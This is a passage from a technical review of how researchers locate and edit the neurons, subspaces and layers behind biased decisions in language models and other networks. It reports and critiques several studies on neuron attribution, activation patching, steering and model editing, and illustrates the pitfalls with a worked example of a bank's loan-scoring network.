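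Deleting the subspace was riskier than averaging it. In admissions, deletion lowered Gemma's bias score to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made the model reject everyone in both tasks.

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the subspace learned from admissions would work for another task or prompt format. Averaging it reduced Gemma's bias score in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. None of the transfers worked for LLaMA.

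The most surprising result came from a prompt that stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name. Gemma had favoured White names, but with this prompt it admitted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 71% of Latino applicants. Averaging the values in the race subspace reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing all of the layer's values with their average did about as well, so the reduction is little evidence about the race subspace in particular.

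### Explicit words and indirect cues

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared explicit and indirect mentions of race at the level of neurons in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main data were sentences from clinical notes. Some named the patient's race, while others gave only an indirect cue, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter.

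The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict race from the values in a model's last layer. The probe learned one direction for each racial group. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose contribution pointed in nearly the same direction as one of these, and kept those that clearly promoted words about the group. The neurons found with probes trained on explicit mentions of race promoted words such as "Asian" and "African", while those found with probes trained on indirect cues promoted words such as "Moscow" and "Vietnam".

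To test these neurons, Hu and colleagues asked the models to choose a patient's race from a sentence with only indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen's most common error was also to label White patients as Asian, while Mistral more often labelled them as Black. The researchers then pushed the outputs of the neurons for the wrong group strongly in the negative direction, multiplying positive outputs by −5 and negative outputs by 5.

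Changing the explicit-word neurons corrected 100% of Qwen's errors, 75% of Mistral's and about 80% of Llama's. Changing the indirect-cue neurons corrected far fewer. The percentages for Qwen and Mistral are based on few patients, because Qwen made only 36 errors in total and Mistral only 21. With a multiplier of 20 instead of 5, Qwen gave an invalid answer 63% of the time. Larger multipliers also made Mistral increasingly answer "Asian" instead of the correct "White".

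When Llama mislabelled White patients as Asian, its indirect-cue neurons for "Asian" had an average output of 0.33. Its explicit-word neurons averaged −0.59, which means they were already pushing against the answer "Asian", yet changing them corrected more errors than changing the indirect-cue neurons. Hu and colleagues conclude that a highly active neuron need not have much causal influence.

The negative value also means that the explicit-word neurons did not cause Llama's errors. The edit compensated for a wrong answer produced elsewhere in the network by making these neurons push against it five times harder. A model that strongly avoids the answer "Asian" could mislabel patients who are Asian. The reported correction rates would not show these new errors, because they cover only patients whom the model had originally got wrong.

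### Scoring neurons by their effect on bias

In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored neurons by how much they contribute to bias, rather than by how strongly they respond to a group. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

First, they find words that make a model guess a person's group with confidence, such as "gentle" and "nurturing" for gender. They measure confidence with the entropy H of the model's probabilities for the groups. If a model gives men and women 50% each, H is 1 bit and 1/H is 1. If it gives 90% and 10%, H falls to 0.47 bits and 1/H rises to 2.1. The score of a neuron with normal output a is

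score = a × ∫₀¹ (slope of 1/H with respect to the neuron's output, at output αa) dα

This score applies Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, to a neuron instead of an input. The path raises the neuron's output from zero to its normal value and is approximated in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is 1/H with the neuron working minus 1/H with it silenced. The score therefore measures the bias that silencing the neuron removes. This is the corrected version of CARE's score that picked out h1 in the bank's network.

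A second version reverses the direction, so the prompt names a group and the model chooses between stereotyped words. The score measures how much the neuron contributes to differences in word probabilities between groups.

Lin and colleagues applied both scores to the values that enter the model's final step, which turns them into word probabilities. They fixed the highest-scoring 10% to 40% of these values at the same constant.

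The StereoSet test offers a model a stereotyped word, an opposite one and an irrelevant one. A model without stereotypes would prefer the stereotyped word to its opposite half the time. Llama-3.1 preferred the stereotyped word in 77% of the gender questions before the change and in 69% or 70% afterwards, depending on the score. It still preferred relevant words at least 98% of the time. When the models predicted people's occupations from biographies, Llama-3.1's accuracy changed by about one percentage point and Llama-3.2's rose.

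Lin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the results for the second score on Winobias. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the stereotyped answer and how often it chose the opposite one.

| Model | Original gap | Highest-scoring neurons fixed | Random neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 1.0 | 19.7 |
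| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 3.0 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 12.4 | 23.8 |

The scores were clearly better than chance in all three models. But random changes also removed more than a third of the gap in Llama-3.2, so they were more effective than Lin and colleagues suggest.

The value at which neurons were fixed mattered about as much as which neurons were fixed. The next table shows how fixing the same 30% of neurons at different values affected Llama-3.1, using the first score and StereoSet's gender questions.

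| Constant | Stereotyped word preferred | Relevant word preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.3% | 100% |
| −2 | 58.2% | 85.9% |
| −1 | 66.4% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 85.9% |

Silencing the neurons slightly increased the bias, even though they were chosen by a score for neurons whose silencing should reduce it. One reason may be that each neuron is scored separately, while the edit changes hundreds together. The scoring sentences also differ from those in StereoSet. The fairest settings at either end of the table damaged the model's language most.

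Lin and colleagues searched for the best constant and share of neurons for each kind of bias. They say they used one half of the data to choose these settings and the other half to test them, except for religion, which had too few questions to split. But for Llama-3.1, the search results for the chosen settings are identical to the final StereoSet results. The final figures may therefore come from the same questions used to choose the settings, which would probably make them somewhat too good.

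Prompting also worked better on BBQ than in the simulated admissions. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different groups, and half of them can't be answered from the text, so the model should choose "unknown". Telling Llama-3.1 to be fair raised its accuracy on these unanswerable questions from 55% to 75%, about the same as with the second score. The instruction lowered accuracy on questions with a clear answer by five points, while the neuron edit lowered it by two.

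### Silencing the neurons that respond most

The most direct test of whether responsive neurons are the right ones to change comes from Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*. They studied Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and the Spanish-English model Salamandra-2B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and gave each neuron the score

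score = average over pairs of |mean output on prompt 1 − mean output on prompt 2|

They then silenced between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons. These are the results for religion on BBQ. Positive numbers mean a model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and negative numbers mean they lean against it.

| Model | Neurons silenced | Answer not in the text | Answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
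| Llama, 1 billion | 0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 40 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 20 | 1.5 | −1.7 |

In the smaller model, silencing five neurons reduced bias on one kind of question but increased it on the other, and silencing 40 increased it on both. In the larger model, silencing five neurons made bias slightly worse. Silencing 20 nearly removed it on one kind of question and reversed it on the other.

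Individual texts also changed, some for better and some for worse. After Martra and colleagues silenced the five neurons that responded most to race, a story about a Black man and a police officer changed from a threat to shoot him to a threat to search him. In a story about a Latino family, the same change introduced neighbours who hated the family for not being white.

Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in their formula, which hides whether a neuron pushes towards a stereotype or against it. The squaring in RUNNER's formula has the same effect.

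For example, suppose the bank's network has a third neuron, h3 = max(0, N − G), which is 1 for women from the rich neighbourhood and 0 for everyone else, and the score is h1 + 0.5 × h2 + 0.5 × h3. The extra half point gets younger women from the rich neighbourhood a loan, so gender no longer changes any decision. But changing gender changes h1 and h3 by one point each for half the applicants, so both neurons have a response score of 0.5.

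| Neurons silenced | Flip rate | Younger people from the rich neighbourhood who get a loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Men and women |
| h3 | 25% | Men only |
| h1 | 25% | Women only |
| h1 and h3 | 0 | Nobody |

Silencing one neuron creates discrimination against women, silencing the other creates discrimination against men, and silencing both removes the discrimination. Martra and colleagues propose to develop a signed score that would distinguish the neurons, using prompts where they know in advance which answer is biased.

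The neuron with the strongest response in the smaller Llama model had a religion score 32% higher than the runner-up's. Silencing it changed the overall bias scores by only about 0.1 points, and five of nine test prompts produced exactly the same text. Other parts of the network may do the same work, or the neuron may respond to religion but have little influence on the answers.

The edits had little effect on other abilities. Across five tests of language, reasoning and general knowledge, the smaller Llama model kept an average of 99.5% of its original performance. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias and general ability use separable parts of the network. I find that conclusion premature, because even the largest edit silenced only 40 of 131,072 neurons, and they did not compare it with silencing 40 random ones. The percentages can also make losses look smaller than they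 are. The model answered only 32% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, so guessing, at 25%, would count as keeping 78% of its performance.

### Steering a whole layer

Single neurons are awkward targets because a model can encode more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) therefore change whole layers, though they accept that this may also affect unrelated information.

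"Tracing Unfair Neural Network Outputs to Protected Attributes and Hidden Neurons by Causal Analysis" tests TabPFN v2, which uses the same type of architecture as a language model but makes predictions from tables. The model has 12 layers and represents each table entry with 192 numbers. The two tasks are predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting reoffending from the COMPAS dataset. In both, the protected attribute is race, recorded as Black or not. The paper measures unfairness as the average change in the predicted probability when race changes.

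Anderson and colleagues silenced the layers one at a time to find the best one to edit. Silencing layer 10 reduced the effect of race the most, but only by 1.6%. Each layer adds its results to those of earlier layers, so most information can pass a silenced layer unchanged.

They then used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's values while the model runs:

v = values for the real record − values for the record with race changed

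new values = old values + α × v

Here v is scaled to length 1, and α, which sets the strength of the change, was 75 in the main comparison. They made the changed records either by changing only the race entry or by having a language model, Llama 3 8B, also change any entries it classified as affected by race. Using both methods on two datasets gave four vectors, and they tried each vector on both datasets.

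Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.018 to 0.154 on the probability scale. Vectors learned on one task also worked on the other, apparently more reliably than Gemma's race subspace did. Vectors from simple race changes usually had larger effects, but one lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. Vectors from the language model's records lowered it by at most 2 points.

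The exception was the vector learned by changing only race in COMPAS. When applied to the same dataset, it reduced the effect modestly up to a strength of about 40, but at 75 the effect was 0.165 larger than without steering. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because changing only race left entries correlated with race unchanged.

Even the successful results may not mean that the model relies less on race. If steering adds the same vector for both versions of a record, it doesn't directly remove the difference between the two versions. As with DICE's repairs, the difference in predicted probability can still shrink if the vector pushes everyone's prediction towards 0 or 1. Comparing the average predicted probability before and after steering would show whether this happened.

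### Are the most responsive parts the right ones to change?

How strongly a part responds to an attribute is a poor guide to whether changing it will reduce bias. The neurons that Martra and colleagues silenced had the strongest responses in the network, and silencing them was about as likely to increase bias as to reduce it. In Llama-3.1, changing the neurons whose activity matched the error was less useful than changing neurons that counteracted it.

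Scores that measure a part's effect on bias did better. Lin and colleagues' comparison with random neurons is the strongest evidence for this across the five studies, but even their scores did not reliably identify the best place to intervene. In Llama-3.2, the average nationality score of neurons in the first layer was about one-ninetieth of that in the last layer. Yet changing the highest-scoring neurons in the first layer reduced the preference for stereotyped words from 66% to 57%, while doing the same in the last layer reduced it only to 63%.

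Changing a part can also reduce bias even when the part doesn't represent the attribute well. Nguyen and Tan found that the race subspace identified in Gemma on a hiring task was hardly better than chance at reproducing the effect of a changed name in admissions. Averaging it still lowered the bias score in admissions from 11.9 to 8.3. They explain that averaging only has to disturb the representation of race, whereas reproducing the effect of a changed name requires replacing it with the right value.

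Developers should therefore choose parts by measuring the effect of the edit they plan to make, at its planned strength and with all the parts changed together. They also need to check each group's acceptance rate, since a single bias score would not have shown LLaMA's reversal in admissions.

### Which models can outsiders test?

The language models in these experiments are small by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion weights. No study tested more than three models, which is too few to show how the results change with size. A list of neurons from one model can't be used for another, and Gemma's subspace stopped working even when the text only changed from sentences to bullet points.

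All the models have published weights, so researchers can read and overwrite the values inside them. When a model's weights are not published, outsiders can still change the name on an application and count how many decisions flip, but only the company that runs the model, or someone it gives access to, can find out which parts are responsible.

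## When does a neuron's measured effect mislead?

Even researchers with full access to a network can measure a neuron's effect correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Freezing neurons made h2 look responsible for the bank's unfairness, although gender never reaches h2, and silencing the Llama neurons that responded most to religion sometimes increased bias. Those mistakes came from measuring the wrong quantity. A well-chosen quantity can also mislead, because the result depends on the value the researcher gives the neuron, what the other neurons do and any shortcuts in the calculation.

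### The value chosen

The table shows how the bank's decisions change when h1 is set to different values. In the fifth row, each applicant gets the h1 value of another randomly chosen applicant.

| Value given to h1 | Applicants approved | Group gap | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 0.70 | – |
| 0 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, its average | 25% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
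| A random applicant's | 55% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.70 |

h1 accounts for 0.40, 0.52 or all of the 0.70 gap, depending on the value it is set to. The gap can also stay the same while the approval rate changes a lot. Between h1 values of 0.4 and 0.5, the approval rate triples but the gap stays at 0.30.

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, found much less sensitivity in image classifiers. They multiplied the weights leading out of each neuron by factors between 0.01 and 0.5 and recorded which neurons had a statistically significant effect. Over 1,000 runs, 98% to 100% of the neurons they identified appeared every time. But they tested only factors that weaken a neuron. In the bank's network, every factor below 0.5 also gives the same gap, 0.30. They also recorded only whether a neuron had a significant effect,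 and the size of an effect can vary much more than whether it is significant.

The best remedy is to choose the value to suit the question. To find out what gender contributes through h1, a developer can use activation patching, which sets h1 to the value it takes on the same form with the other gender. A developer who freezes neurons instead should report results for several values.

### States the network never reaches

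When we freeze h1 at 1, a quarter of the applicants end up with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. No real application produces this combination, because h1 is 1 only for people from the rich neighbourhood, and their address also adds a point to h2. The bank's score is a simple sum, so we can still work out the effect on the score. In a deeper network, later neurons may respond to such a combination in ways that don't reflect how the network treats real people.

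Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying single neurons' values makes it hard to avoid combinations outside the normal range. Suppose two neurons' normal values, plotted against each other, fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first neuron's value at the rightmost point with the second's at the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. Enough copying will produce points outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In the bank's network, the normal values form such a box with the corner at h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 missing, so copying can produce that combination.

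This can produce a false confirmation. In a small example, one neuron computes max(0, a + b − c − d) from four values in the previous layer, and it outputs zero for every normal input of class A or class B. Researchers try to turn class B into class A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes one class B input from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron now outputs 0.5, which alone changes the network's answer to A. The network never uses this neuron to recognise class A, although the experiment makes it appear to.

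Such side effects can stay hidden until another part of the input changes. In an extended version of the example, the network normally predicts a third class only if a context value exceeds 1. After the same edit, that threshold drops to 0.75.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on real models, and all three moved the internal values outside their normal distribution. One was a learned subspace swap, the kind of edit Nguyen and Tan used on Gemma. Unusual values are harmless if they don't affect later layers, so this doesn't invalidate the results, but someone should check them.

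To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty while learning the subspace, which keeps the edited values close to those of real inputs with the same features. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the values closer to normal without making the swaps less accurate. In a small artificial network, subspaces learned this way also transferred better to new classes. The penalty lowers the risk that an edit will activate a normally inactive neuron but can't rule it out, so a developer can also check for neurons that become active only after the edit. For the bank, copying h1 between forms that differ only in gender is safe, because every resulting combination occurs among real applicants.

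### Neurons that do the same job

Testing one neuron at a time can make duplicate neurons look as if they don't matter. Suppose the bank's network has two copies of h1, each feeding the score with weight 1. The decisions are the same as before, with a flip rate of 0.25. Silencing either copy leaves the flip rate at 0.25, because the other copy is enough to get every man from the rich neighbourhood a loan. Silencing both copies lowers it to 0.

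Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found similar duplication in language models. They studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. In each of five models, they identified late layers that pushed towards the wrong sign. Removing one layer's contribution usually did little. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing the contributions of five layers together reduced the model's preference for the wrong sign by 4.25 points in one kind of problem and 7.09 in another, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Phi-4, removing the contributions of 15 layers reduced the preference by only 1.34 points, compared with a typical preference of 17.8.

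Recording the score as well as the decision helps in simple cases. With two copies of h1, the mean effect of gender on the score is 1.0, and silencing one copy halves it. In other cases, the developer has to test sets of neurons together. The two copies have a joint effect of 0.25 on the flip rate, but their separate effects add up to 0, so the whole effect comes from their interaction.

The Shapley value divides this effect between them. Silencing the first copy removes nothing and silencing the second removes 0.25, so averaged over both orders, each copy gets 0.125. This is better than zero, but with ten copies each would get only 0.025, and a developer looking for large scores could miss all ten. Testing every set of neurons is infeasible for most networks, since 124 hidden neurons form about 2 × 10³⁷ sets. A search that adds one neuron at a time and keeps only improvements would also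 fail, because silencing the first copy improves nothing. Dasu and colleagues' simulated annealing can get past this step because it can accept changes that bring no improvement.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause covers joint causes and applies to one decision at a time. In a network with two copies of h1, a younger man from the rich neighbourhood scores 2.5. Changing one copy to 0 lowers his score to 1.5, which still gets him the loan, but changing both lowers it to 0.5 and he is rejected. The pair is therefore a cause of his approval, though neither copy alone is. A younger woman from the same neighbourhood scores 0.5 because both copies are 0. Changing either copy to 1 would get her the loan, so each copy alone is a cause of her rejection. Averaging the neurons' effects would hide this difference between their roles in his approval and her rejection.

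The definition also allows us to hold other variables at their actual values. This matters when one neuron is a backup for another. Suppose the network has a single h1 and a backup neuron

b = max(0, G + N − 1 − h1)

which also feeds the score with weight 1. Normally b is 0 for everyone. If we silence h1, b takes over its job and no decision changes. If we hold b at 0 while silencing h1, the younger man loses his loan, so the definition correctly identifies h1 as the cause. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of compensation in language models, where later layers make up for a part that researchers have removed. Holding the later layers at their recorded values would reveal what the removed part normally contributes.

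### Neurons that do several jobs

The neuron h2 responds to both neighbourhood and age. If we copy its value from an older man in the rich neighbourhood into the network's run on a younger woman from the poor one, her score rises from 0 to 1 and she gets the loan. We can't tell from this whether his address or his age made the difference. If we instead copy h2 from someone who differs from her only in neighbourhood, or only in age, her score rises by half a point, so the two contribute equally.

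This remedy works because we know what h2 does. A neuron in a language model may respond to many concepts, and nobody has a list of them. Cirillo and colleagues point out that an intervention on such a neuron disturbs the causal paths of all its concepts at once. A common remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values x as a longer list of features f, most of them zero for any given input:

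f = max(0, W × x + b)

reconstruction of x = V × f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty encourages each feature to stand for one concept, which a researcher can then change separately. But the features may not include the concept the researcher wants to study, so a developer who finds no feature for race can't conclude that the model ignores race.

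A measured effect can mislead when the same part of a network has both a useful and a harmful role. For example, the late layers of Llama that write wrong minus signs in determinant calculations also write the right ones. When Agarwal and colleagues pushed these layers away from minus signs, 35% of the minus signs they tested in wrong calculations changed to plus, but so did 95% of those in correct calculations (131 of 138). If they had tested only the wrong calculations, they would have thought these layers were the source of the errors and missed that they write minus signs in general. A "gender" neuron that a model also needs for ordinary grammar could mislead a developer in the same way.

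### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching is a quicker, gradient-based estimate of what activation patching measures. It covers every part of the network with one run on each of the two inputs and one calculation of gradients. If M is the output measure, a is a part's normal value and a′ is the value from the other input, the estimate is

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

This assumes that M changes at the same rate all the way from a to a′. Suppose the bank converted scores into probabilities with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − score))), which rises steeply around the threshold. For a younger woman from the rich neighbourhood, copying h1 from a man's form raises the probability of a loan from 0.007 to 0.993. The curve is almost flat at her score of 0.5, so the shortcut estimates an increase of only 0.066, while the actual increase is 0.987.

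Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error is

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is a′ − a, and H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how its rate of change itself changes. One more gradient calculation is enough to work this out and add it to the estimate. For the woman above, the corrected estimate is 0.39. Dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.99.

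The relevant curvature comes from the rest of the network after the patched part, but earlier fixes used only the curvature of the part itself. Zhang and Wang found that the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated, and that correcting with the part's own curvature produced errors above 750%, larger than with no correction.

The estimates were compared with real patching in models with up to 9 billion weights. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "names" task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

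| Model and task | Shortcut | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names, except in the Pythia case, where a single correction overshot. It hardly helps with facts, so a developer can't assume the corrected estimates are accurate.

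Errors of this size change which parts look responsible. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but the shortcut underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. This head scored 1.32, well above their suggested limit of 0.3. In Pythia, that limit flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were that wrong. The score is therefore best used to decide which parts to patch properly.

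Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared patching with another quick method in two reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The quick method calculates, without gradients, how much each of 64 parts adds directly to the final score. In one comparison of two answers, the last three feed-forward layers of the Skywork model made the largest direct contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but patching them barely changed the score. Patching the first feed-forward layer changed it by 30.3 points. Across three categories, the average rank correlation between direct contributions and patching effects was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the other model.

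Nadaf's explanation is that other paths compensate when a late layer changes. That can't be the main reason for the last layer, because no later layer is left to compensate. The last layer may add about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its values makes no difference, just as swapping h2 makes no difference between forms that differ only in gender. The early layers' effects also look suspicious. The scores of good and bad answers in that category differed by only 6.4 points on average, so a change of 30.3 suggests that the patch disrupted the model. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of answers. The study gives good reason not to treat contributions as causes, but it doesn't establish that patching found the right parts.

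### Finding a neuron and fixing the output

The bank's repair to h2 showed that the best place to make a repair need not be where the problem is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in a language model in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added random noise to the model's representation of "Paris", then restored the original values a few layers at a time and measured how far the probability of "France" recovered. They also rewrote each fact with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer.

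At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the layer's measured effect on recalling a fact and the success of editing that fact there was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the measured effect raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. Edits achieved over 96% of the possible change in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in edit success to explain. But the results were similar on other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases.

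In the later paper *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make the 7-billion-weight model Alpaca more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When the edit simply added a fixed vector, heads chosen for how well they distinguished true from false answers clearly beat random heads. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit, random heads did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each as effective as retraining across the whole model.

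This weakens the evidence from Lin and colleagues, who found that fixing high-scoring neurons at a constant worked better than fixing random ones. Fixing a neuron at a constant is also a simple edit. Their scores are useful for anyone planning to make that edit, but a better edit to random neurons might have worked just as well.

Location matters for some edits. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), replacing the located neurons with random ones made edits to facts less successful, although ignoring location only slightly reduced ROME's performance. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining only 800 located parts of Mistral-7B with retraining 800 random parts. The located parts had no substantial advantage for skills such as arithmetic. They were slightly better for removing knowledge of biology, with 73.6% forgotten compared with 71.6%, and less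 damage to other abilities.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to training changing which parts of the model matter. In one task, choosing gendered pronouns, the model was already over 85% accurate, but retraining still replaced many of the parts that mattered. Results for arithmetic improved considerably when they chose parts using a model that had already finished the training, but a developer doesn't have that information in advance.

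The most recent evidence comes from sign errors. In all five models, between 70% and 100% of the wrong signs had their strongest support in the last quarter of the network, but the same edit in that quarter changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in new problems. Phi-4 had the highest share of wrong signs with their strongest support there and was the hardest to change, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before running the final test. They call Phi-4 the best-localised model, but a quarter of a network is a large area, and the work in Phi-4 is spread over about 15 layers. A stricter definition of location might have made the result less surprising.

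*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that a weak trial version of an edit predicted the effects of stronger versions much better than the edit's location did. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that the same change can work in one context and fail in another. In that study, restricting the search to directions that could strongly affect the output improved the median effect of the edits by 17% to 118% across models. A developer could try a small change to the chosen neurons on varied applications before applying the full edit.

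### Would another sample or training run give the same neurons?

A neuron's effect differs from one input to the next. Among the bank's women, copying h1 from a man's form raises the score by 0.2 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.4, because the score rises only for those from the rich neighbourhood. A sample of ten women has about an 11% chance of including none from the rich neighbourhood, and h1 would then appear to have no effect.

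Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small. Exact patching effects varied between inputs. Effects estimated with the gradient shortcut varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A large standard deviation makes a ranking from a small sample unreliable, but it isn't necessarily an error. It can mean that the effect is concentrated in one group, as in the bank's figures.

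Researchers can make the results more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method whose results from different samples of 1,000 prompts agreed at least as well as those of a standard gradient method. It also found that a model uses different parts for differently worded prompts, so researchers should analyse each wording separately. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly delete random subsets of the data to find parts that don't depend on a few examples. They ran the method 40 times on image classifiers with different random seeds, which determine its random choices. For any two runs, over 95% of the parts selected by either were selected by both.

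Those seeds affect only the analysis of a network that has already been trained. Training starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a network that makes the same decisions with different neurons. The bank's networks with one and two copies of h1 are such a pair. Silencing h1 can remove every flip in the network with one copy, but the other network needs both copies silenced. Even if repeated analyses of one network agree, a developer can't assume the result will hold for the next network trained.

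## Can developers use these attributions as explanations?

If a developer has measured a neuron's effect correctly and gets the same result when they repeat the analysis, they can write in a bug report that, for example, neuron 15 in layer 2 contributes to discrimination. Whether this explains anything depends on what the report's readers want to know.

### Four questions about a fault

A developer may want to know whether a fault exists, where it is, why it arose, or how a particular change would affect it. The table shows how far the two kinds of experiment answer these questions for the bank's network.

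| Question | Changing entries on the form | Freezing or patching neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | Gender flips 25% of decisions | No answer without a separate measure of unfairness |
| Where is it? | Among younger applicants from the rich neighbourhood | In h1 |
| Why did it arise? | No answer | No answer |
| What would a change do? | Answers for changes to the form | Answers for the exact edit tested |

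Neuron experiments don't help answer the first question, because a developer needs a measure such as the flip rate before they can see whether freezing a neuron lowers it. Both kinds of experiment answer the second question, but the attribute experiments identify the people affected, while the neuron experiments identify a part of the network.

The developer can't answer the third question with either experiment. Like DICE's choice of layer, the result doesn't show whether the network copied biased decisions or learned a bad rule from fair decisions that included too few women from the rich neighbourhood. To find out, the developer would have to examine the past decisions or retrain the network on altered data.

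Predictions are reliable only for the change the developer tested. Freezing h1 at 0 reduces the group gap to 0.30, and a bank that makes this edit will get that result as long as its applicants stay the same. But the developer could not predict from the 25% flip rate that deleting gender and retraining would leave a gap of 0.60.

Even the location can be uncertain. In a network that predicts income from census data, DICE chose neuron 15 because it had the highest on-off contrast, 18.3%, but neuron 24 in the same layer had 16.3%. The result also doesn't show what neuron 15 responds to. We know that h1 picks out men from the rich neighbourhood because we can read its formula, but a neuron in the second layer combines first-layer outputs that are already mixtures of many entries. A developer would have to find out which people activate neuron 15 and what they have in common.

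In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi and colleagues compare their method to pinpointing suspicious fragments of code, and write that it "is not to furnish explanations or interpretations" of the network. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because a programmer who finds a suspicious line of code can usually read it, which is harder to do with a neuron.

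### Useful without explaining

Attributions can still save a developer work. In an hour, DICE generated about 230,000 test cases for the census network. Six reached the maximum of 5.3 bits of protected information, 29 reached 5.2 bits and 112 reached 5.1. A developer can read those six records in a few minutes instead of going through all 230,000. But the bit count doesn't measure how far apart the outputs are, so those six people may not be the ones treated worst.

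Developers can also use attributions to limit a repair to certain neurons. Repairing the neurons CARE chose reduced unfairness with much less loss of accuracy than repairing random ones. Attributions can also help developers choose a remedy, as Zhang and Sun's scores did. In both cases there is reason to doubt that the scores identified the source of the unfairness. That matters less if developers only want a good repair, because they can judge the scores by how the repaired network treats new applicants.

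### What people do with explanations

Studies with people have mostly tested explanations based on inputs. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 American crowd workers to judge a logistic regression model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data and included race as an input. Some participants saw predictions from a version trained on the original data, and others from a version trained on data the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias.

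Each participant read six cases with one of four kinds of explanation and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. Two kinds described the model in general, using either the weight it gave each input or statistics about each category of people. The other two were about the particular defendant. One reported what had happened to people with similar records, and the other listed the changes that would have reversed the prediction, which amounts to a flip test for one person.

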